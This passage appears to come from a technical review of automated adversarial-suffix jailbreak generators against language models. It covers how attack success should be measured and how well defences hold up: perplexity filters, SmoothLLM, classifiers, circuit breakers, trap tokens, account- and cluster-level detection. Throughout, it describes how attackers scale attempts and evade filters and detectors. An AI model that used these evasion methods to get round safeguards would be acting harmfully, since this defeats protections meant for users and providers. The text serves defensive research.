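ASR@N measures whether an attacker can get at least one harmful response within N attempts. This is the relevant measure for suffix generators, because an attacker who can recognize a success can discard the failures. Repeated success measures whether a particular prompt works reliably, which matters if people copy and share it. A model with a low rate of repeated success may still be vulnerable to an attacker who keeps trying.

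Monteuuis and colleagues also used repetition to test the judge. They ran four attacks, none based on GCG suffixes, against five open models. Requiring ten "harmful" verdicts from the judge instead of one lowered success rates by 12 to 24 percentage points. Randomness in the judge's output caused the drop, which disappeared when they set the judge's temperature, the setting that controls this randomness, to zero. With ten verdicts required, one attack's success rate was 32% at a temperature of 1 and 86% at zero.

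The sizes of these effects are uncertain because the paper gives the number of test requests as 10 in one place and 1,000 in another. With 10 requests, one changed verdict can move the success rate by 10 percentage points.

Repeated judging removes only random mistakes. A deterministic judge that overrates a certain kind of answer will overrate it every time. Finding such mistakes requires a different judge or a person.

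A compromise is to keep trying different suffixes but require several successes per request, as Schwinn and colleagues recommend. Suppose no suffix works and the judge has a false-positive rate of 1%. With 200 attempts per request, requiring at least five successes cuts the reported success rate from 87% to 5%. If suffixes work on 5% of attempts and the judge makes no mistakes, 97% of requests still meet this threshold. These figures assume that attempts and mistakes are independent. If the judge's mistakes cluster, five false successes on the same request are much more likely.

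### What a sound report should state

An attack that makes many attempts needs a baseline with the same number of attempts and no suffix. Chouldechova and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B-Chat 160 unmodified requests 50 times each, at a high temperature, and measured a success rate of 83%. Many of those requests were not really harmful, which is another reason to measure the baseline on the same requests as the attack.

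The per-attempt rate is useful because it is easier to correct for the judge's mistakes than ASR@N. If the judge recognizes a share $t$ of real successes and wrongly approves a share $f$ of failures, the measured rate $q$ and the real rate $p$ are related by

$$q = tp + f(1-p), \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = \frac{q-f}{t-f}$$

Suppose the measured rate is 5% and $t$ is 90%. The real rate is then 4.5% if the false-positive rate is 1%, but 1.2% if it is 4%. If all requests are equally difficult and attempts are independent, these real rates give an ASR@100 of 99% and 69%, respectively.

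The judge's error rates should be measured on the same target model and attack that are being evaluated. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks on two models both have a real success rate of 50%. The judge is 80% accurate on both models but makes different kinds of mistakes on each, so the measured rates are 46% and 60%. They also suspect that gibberish suffixes cause more false positives, because such suffixes can lead the target model to produce confused answers that look like compliance.

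To show directly that a judge's false-positive rate is below one in 3,900, people would have to label about 12,000 harmless responses without finding a single mistake. For ASR@N, it is usually easier to have people read the apparent successes for each request until they find a real one. Liao and Sun checked apparent successes by hand in their GPT tests, so those results are less exposed to false positives than the Llama-2 results.

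Confidence intervals should be based on the number of requests, not the number of responses. AmpleGCG's 81% success rate on 100 requests has a 95% interval of about 72% to 87%, even though the test involved up to 10,000 responses. Repeated runs should redo every random step of the procedure. SALSA's five runs on Llama-2-13b-chat drew new suffixes from the same trained generator, so their spread excludes the variation that retraining would add.

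Severity should be measured separately, because a vague answer and a detailed one both count as one success. Nguyen and colleagues recommend reporting how severe the harm is apart from how fully the model complied. For ASR@N, a report could give the most severe confirmed response to each request and show how many requests reach each severity level.

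## Defending against a stream of new suffixes

To keep ASR@200 below 10%, a defender has to hold the per-attempt success rate below about 0.05%, or one success in 1,900 attempts. This follows from the formula for equally difficult requests and independent attempts, since $1-(1-p)^{200}$ reaches 10% at

$$p = 1-0.9^{1/200} \approx 0.053\%$$

With 1,000 attempts per request, the limit falls to about 0.01%.

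AmpleGCG's suffixes worked on Llama-2-7B-Chat about 5.5% of the time when it generated 200 per request, so a defence would have to stop 99 of every 100 successes to be effective. Stopping a random 90% of them would leave a success rate of 0.55%, and 200 attempts would still break about two-thirds of the requests. The attacker can offset this defence by making ten times as many attempts.

Trying new suffixes helps an attacker much less if the defence's mistakes depend on the request rather than the suffix. Suppose a filter blocks 90% of harmful requests whatever suffix follows them, and misses the other 10% every time. No number of suffixes can then raise the attacker's success rate above 10%. A good defence against a generator therefore relies on something that stays the same between attempts, such as the request, the harmful answer or the sender.

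Blocking a list of known suffixes offers little protection against a generator that keeps producing new ones. When Kumar and colleagues attacked a hardened version of Llama-2, about two-thirds of the successful suffixes were new, so even blocking every training suffix would have stopped only about a third of the successes. Cutting a 5.5% success rate by a third would still leave ASR@200 above 99%.

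### Checking or altering the input

A perplexity filter blocks text to which a language model assigns too low a probability. Liao and Sun set the threshold at the highest perplexity of any request without a suffix in their test, so the filter let all of those requests through. The prompts with AmpleGCG's suffixes had an average perplexity of about 4,200, and the filter stopped all of them. Liao and Sun later altered the prompts so that most of the attacks passed the filter and still worked.

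The threshold is also a poor guide to how ordinary users would be affected. Plain AdvBench requests are short English sentences, while real users also paste in code, tables and error messages, which can look improbable too. A provider would have to set the threshold using its own traffic, and a looser threshold would let more suffixes through.

Random perturbation can defend against gibberish suffixes because they often stop working when a few characters change. SmoothLLM sends the model several randomly altered copies of a prompt and goes with the majority of the answers. The vote is important because an altered copy can succeed by luck, and random changes to letters are themselves a form of attack. If each altered copy of a successful prompt still works 30% of the time, independently, a majority of nine copies will work about 10% of the time. That is a large reduction for a single suffix,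 but a generator with a 5.5% success rate without the defence would still break about two-thirds of requests in 200 attempts each.

In *Snare*, Du, Fang and colleagues (2026) compared several defences on 100 requests to each of three open models. The table gives average success rates for GCG, for the readable prompts of AutoDAN, and for all five attacks tested. WildGuard is a language model trained to recognize harmful requests. Here it checks the prompt before the target model answers.

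| Defence | GCG | AutoDAN | All five attacks | Added delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 35% | 46% | 53% | none |
| Perplexity filter | 5% | 46% | 36% | 0.1 seconds |
| SmoothLLM | 4% | 38% | 23% | 39 seconds |
| WildGuard | 0% | 2% | under 1% | 2.3 seconds |

The perplexity filter and SmoothLLM work well against gibberish but do little against readable prompts. AdvPrompter's suffixes for Vicuna-7B would presumably pass a perplexity filter as easily as AutoDAN's prompts did. WildGuard stops both kinds, perhaps because it classifies prompts by the content of the request rather than by how the text looks. But Du and colleagues did not test any learned generator. They also don't report how many harmless requests WildGuard blocks, which matters because a guard model that blocked everything would also reduce attack success to 0%.

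### Classifiers on inputs and outputs

A classifier can check the request, the answer or both. Checking the answer is especially useful against a stream of new suffixes, because weapon-making instructions look much the same whichever suffix was used.

Anthropic's first system had one classifier for requests and another for answers. The company trained both on synthetic examples generated from a "constitution", a written description of allowed and forbidden content. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the system caused about 19 more refusals in a sample of 5,000 real conversations with Claude, an increase of 0.38 percentage points. It also increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%.

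Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that checking requests and answers separately could miss harmful exchanges in which each looked innocent. They replaced the separate checks with a classifier that reads the answer alongside the request while the model is still writing. To save computing, they then added a lighter classifier in front, which passes only suspicious exchanges to the main one. They paid testers to look for jailbreaks that worked across eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They counted an attack as a serious vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of these questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

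| System | Queries by testers | Serious vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per 100,000 queries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 |
| Two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 |

The counts are so small that, if the first two systems were equally robust, chance would produce a gap at least this large in the same direction about a quarter of the time. Expert testers outside the programme also found jailbreaks for the two-stage version that worked across the questions, though this took considerable effort and automated tools.

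The final version adds a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity while it answers. Cunningham and colleagues report that the system flagged 0.05% of real traffic. At that rate, it would refuse about 500 conversations in a million, compared with 3,800 at the first system's rate. They also report that in more than 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found an attack that got fully detailed answers to all eight questions. According to Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers*, the system adds only about 1% to computing costs.

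These results don't give a per-attempt success rate for suffixes. The testers were people who developed strategies over many queries, and a strategy counted only if it worked on most of the questions. The classifiers also cover a narrow range of subjects, which helps keep false refusals low. Much of AdvBench concerns fraud, hacking or defamation, which a weapons classifier isn't meant to block. Covering every subject in AdvBench would probably cause more false refusals, since people often ask about many of those subjects for harmless reasons.

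### Circuit breakers

Defenders can also change the target model. Circuit breakers are a form of training that acts on the model's internal activity instead of teaching it to write refusals. The training redirects the patterns that accompany harmful output, so that the model can't continue a harmful answer even after it has begun one. In principle, the defender doesn't need to anticipate what the suffix will look like.

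Kumar and colleagues applied circuit breakers to Llama-2-7B-Chat and attacked it with AmpleGCG-Plus, using 200 suffixes per request. The attack succeeded on none of their 100 test requests, compared with 95 on the undefended model under the same two judges. They then tried all 520 AdvBench requests, and the attack succeeded on 10 (1.9%, 95% confidence interval about 1.0% to 3.5%).

All ten must come from the 420 requests outside the test set. The generator had trained on many of those, which may explain the result, but chance could also explain it. If ten breakable requests were scattered at random over AdvBench, a sample of 100 would miss all of them about 12% of the time.

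The attack found 65 successful suffixes in about 104,000 attempts, a success rate of 0.06%, which is slightly above the defender's limit. At that rate, the simple formula predicts that 200 attempts would break about 12% of requests. The attack broke far fewer because all its successes were on ten requests, which had an average of 6.5 successful suffixes each. About 3% of attempts on those ten worked, not far below the average for the undefended model. The remaining weakness is therefore a few requests that are almost as easy to break as before, rather than a small chance of failure on every request.

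A developer could examine those few requests and train on similar ones. Kumar and colleagues suspect, but didn't test, that circuit breakers fail on harmful internal patterns that were absent from the defence's training. If they're right, this kind of repair would be worthwhile. They also don't report checking the ten successes by hand, so both judges may have wrongly counted some of them as successes.

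Two hundred failed attempts don't show that a request is safe, because if the success rate per attempt is very low, the first success may take many more. The generator had also learned from suffixes for the undefended model, so the result is closer to a transfer test than to an attack aimed at the defence. Kumar and colleagues point out that researchers could collect training suffixes against a model with circuit breakers, but did not do this themselves.

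The paper also cites evidence that circuit breakers make a model refuse more harmless requests, and says that many defences reduce a model's usefulness too much to be practical. It does not measure this loss of usefulness in its own defended model.

### Snare, a trap for suffix searches

Snare defends against the search that produces suffixes. The defender picks 100 trap tokens that rarely occur in normal text, then fine-tunes the model to steer the search towards suffixes containing them. The search either gets stuck on suffixes that don't work or finds one that the defender can recognize by its trap tokens.

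Let $\mathcal{L}(s)$ be the loss that an attacker tries to minimize, and let $s'$ be the suffix $s$ with one token replaced by a trap token. Two of the terms in Snare's training objective are

$$\max\big(0,\; \mathcal{L}(s')-\mathcal{L}(s)+\gamma\big) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \max\big(0,\; \eta-\mathcal{L}(s')\big)$$

The first term penalizes the model unless the trap token lowers the loss by at least $\gamma$, so a search tends to accept the token. The second penalizes the model if the loss with the trap token falls below $\eta$, which keeps the harmful answer unlikely. A third steers the gradient toward trap tokens. A fourth trains the model to respond to them with a harmless answer that contains no refusal, which fools attackers who stop searching once they get an answer without a refusal phrase.

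Du and colleagues report that Snare cut the success rate from 53% to 1% across five attacks and three models. The 1% excludes jailbreaks that the defender could trace. The models still gave harmful answers in 124 of 1,500 cases (8.3%), and tracing caught 109 of them. To reach the 1% rate, a provider would have to block traced prompts, not just log them.

The tracing rate of 88% also depends heavily on one attack, which accounted for 91 of the 124 jailbreaks. All 91 were traced. Tracing succeeded for 18 of the 33 jailbreaks (55%) from the other four attacks, including four of nine from GCG. False traces affected about 0.2% of harmless texts on two of the models but 5% on Vicuna-13B. Vicuna also had the largest drop in general ability, with its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, falling from 54.6% to 50.4%. The other two models lost less than two points.

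GCG failed on all requests to the Qwen model even when the attacker knew every trap token and searched for 4,000 steps. This result is encouraging, but Du and colleagues ran these adaptive tests with one attack on one model.

A generator trained on other models never searches the defended model, so it can't fall into the trap. There is also no particular reason to expect trap tokens in its suffixes. Any protection would have to come from how fine-tuning changes the model's response to suffixes in general. Du and colleagues found that suffixes made for the original models stopped working on the Snare versions, which suggests that fine-tuning does provide this protection. But they did not try hundreds of suffixes per request, so their results don't show whether Snare meets the 0.05% limit.

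### Detecting the attack across many requests

All these defences check each prompt separately. But an attacker with a generator has to send hundreds of prompts that contain the same request, so a provider that looks at them together has much more evidence of an attack.

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, call a defence stateful if it records past queries. In their version, the provider tracks each account and blocks it when the accumulated evidence points to misuse. They designed this mainly for attackers who split a harmful task into innocent-looking questions, and found such questions much harder to recognize individually than ordinary jailbreak prompts. Suffix attacks should be easier to detect, because every prompt contains the complete harmful request.

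Account-level detection makes repeated attempts riskier for the attacker. If a monitor has an independent 5% chance of detecting each attempt, the chance that 200 attempts all go undetected is $0.95^{200}$, or about one in 29,000. If the provider suspends the account after ten attempts, a generator with a 5.5% success rate breaks 43% of requests instead of nearly all of them. If a filter also stops 90% of successes, that figure falls to about 5%.

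False alarms accumulate in the same way. If a classifier wrongly flags 0.05% of harmless conversations, someone who has 1,000 conversations has a 39% chance of at least one false flag. Requiring three flags before suspension lowers the chance of a wrongful suspension to 1.4%, if the mistakes are independent. They may not be, because a toxicologist or a security researcher could trigger the same mistake every week.

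Rate limits slow the attack down, though they don't make any single suffix less likely to work. A limit of ten flagged prompts a day would stretch 200 attempts over 20 days. A limit on all prompts would also affect busy legitimate users, so it makes more sense to limit only prompts that have already raised suspicion or closely resemble earlier ones.

Brown and colleagues acknowledge that attackers can switch accounts. A provider can counter this by comparing queries across all its users, which Sabolić, Basani and colleagues (2026) tested in *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking*. They describe providers' current classifiers as primarily stateless, meaning each verdict ignores earlier queries. In their system, a model converts each query into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and queries with similar numbers form a cluster. When a cluster reaches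 a set size, a language model checks whether a sample of its queries, taken together, looks like an attack. If so, the system blocks every later query that falls into the cluster.

They tested this on 35 harmful requests with two attacks that repeatedly revise a prompt. The success rate of Boundary Point Jailbreaking, which relies only on whether the classifier blocked each query, fell from 77% to zero. The success rate of PAIR, in which a language model rewrites the prompt, fell from 80% to 9%. Clustering also stopped Best-of-N, which sends random variations of a request until one works. Best-of-N is the closest of the three to a suffix generator, since both rely on many attempts at the same request. Sabolić and colleagues did not test a generator. They counted an attack as successful if the system let the harmful request through, and did not check how a model would answer it.

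The system blocked 3.5% of harmless queries, ten times as many as the stateless classifier (0.35%), which is probably too many for a general-purpose service. Harmless users also ask similar questions, and one wrong verdict on a cluster affects everyone whose queries fall into it. However, the system was a prototype built from general-purpose models, and its designers did not try to lower the rate. Attackers can also adapt, and attacks designed with the clustering in mind succeeded on up to 100% of the requests.

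### Generators as tools for defenders

A defender can use a generator to test whether a defence meets the limit, since a test with one suffix per request is too small to detect such low success rates. Kumar and colleagues note that circuit breakers had already shown strong resistance to GCG. AmpleGCG-Plus found ten requests on which they still failed, but it needed tens of thousands of attempts.

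The generated suffixes can also serve as training data. Paulus and colleagues used AdvPrompter to generate 2,000 adversarial prompts for each of two open models, paired each prompt with a refusal, and fine-tuned each model on its own pairs. The table shows attack success rates on requests held out from training, measured by checking responses against a list of refusal phrases.

| Model | 1 suffix, before | 1 suffix, after | 6 suffixes, before | 6 suffixes, after | MMLU, before | MMLU, after |
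| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vicuna-7B | 43.3% | 0.9% | 81.8% | 3.8% | 47.1% | 46.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 58.7% | 0.0% | 93.3% | 1.9% | 59.4% | 59.1% |

Hardening Vicuna cut the success rate of a single suffix by a factor of nearly 50, but the suffixes tested came from the same generator that had supplied the training data. When Paulus and colleagues trained AdvPrompter further against the hardened models, it was still about a third as effective as against the originals. For Vicuna, that would mean a success rate of about 14% per attempt. Ten suffixes would then break 78% of requests, assuming that all requests were equally difficult and attempts were independent.

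Much of the improvement was therefore specific to the suffixes the generator was producing at the time. Paulus and colleagues suggest alternating between training the generator and training the target, but they stopped after one round. Each further round might make the target more resistant to suffixes in general, or it might just move the generator on to another kind.

They did not test the hardened models against GCG's gibberish or any other attack. Du and colleagues provide some indirect evidence that refusal training doesn't reliably carry over. They fine-tuned three models to refuse harmful requests, then attacked them with AutoDAN. The success rate fell from 29% to 14% on Llama-3-8B and from 49% to 20% on Vicuna-13B, but stayed at about 61% on Qwen-2.5-7B. Snare's more elaborate training did carry over to attacks without suffixes, reducing the success rate from 38% to 4% for handwritten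 jailbreaks and from 17% to 6% for PAIR.

The nearly unchanged MMLU scores show that AdvPrompter's adversarial training did little damage to the models' knowledge. But MMLU consists of exam questions, so it doesn't measure how often the models refuse harmless requests. AdvPrompter's suffixes read like ordinary English, and a model trained to refuse prompts containing them might also refuse harmless requests that contain ordinary phrases about lectures or fiction. Testing this would require harmless requests worded like the suffixes.

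Rajput and Subramanyam propose a larger cycle for SALSA, which they have not built. The generator would suggest suffixes, and a filter would keep the new and valid ones. The developer would test these on the current model and add the successful ones to the model's next round of safety training. Rajput and Subramanyam also expect that SALSA would need fresh training data from time to time, because new safety training changes which suffixes work.

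### Whether to release a generator

A generator helps attackers for the same reasons it helps defenders, and the three groups that built generators of gibberish suffixes took different positions on releasing them.

Liao and Sun wrote that they would not put AmpleGCG directly online, because malicious users could quickly deploy it against open and closed models. They planned to publish the code for keeping all of GCG's candidates, and considered this low-risk because GCG's own code was already public. They would share generated suffixes, and possibly the generator, with verified organizations on request. But the same version of the paper says that the models are available online.

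Kumar and colleagues say in their abstract that they publicly release AmpleGCG-Plus and its training data, but their ethics section describes a controlled release in which users must state their research affiliation and intended use. They judge the added risk to be low because GCG's code and the AmpleGCG models are already public. They also consider the wide deployment of vulnerable models more dangerous than the release of a tool for testing them.

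Rajput and Subramanyam plan to offer SALSA and its data only for academic research. They too argue that the vulnerability exists regardless of their work, and that defenders need to sample attacks at scale to detect and train against them. But they conclude that restricting access is worthwhile because it makes casual misuse harder.

If each release is justified by what is already public, it makes the next one look less risky, even if the series as a whole makes attacks much easier. This justification also leaves out the computing that a generator saves. GCG's code lets anyone search for suffixes, but producing AmpleGCG's training data would take more than 500 hours of computing, which a released generator makes unnecessary.

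The harm from generated suffixes depends on the target. Someone with an open model's weights hardly needs them, because a small amount of fine-tuning can undo safety training, according to work cited by Paulus and colleagues. There is little evidence that they work at all on recent closed models. The clearest risk is to older or weakly protected services that still rely on the model's own refusals.

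Open release could also let independent researchers run comparisons missing from the original papers, such as comparing a generator with random suffixes from its own training data or testing it against the newer defences. Controlled access would allow the same work if the groups grant it readily and check who is asking. Requiring users only to state their affiliation and purpose on a form will deter some casual misuse, but it won't stop anyone willing to lie.
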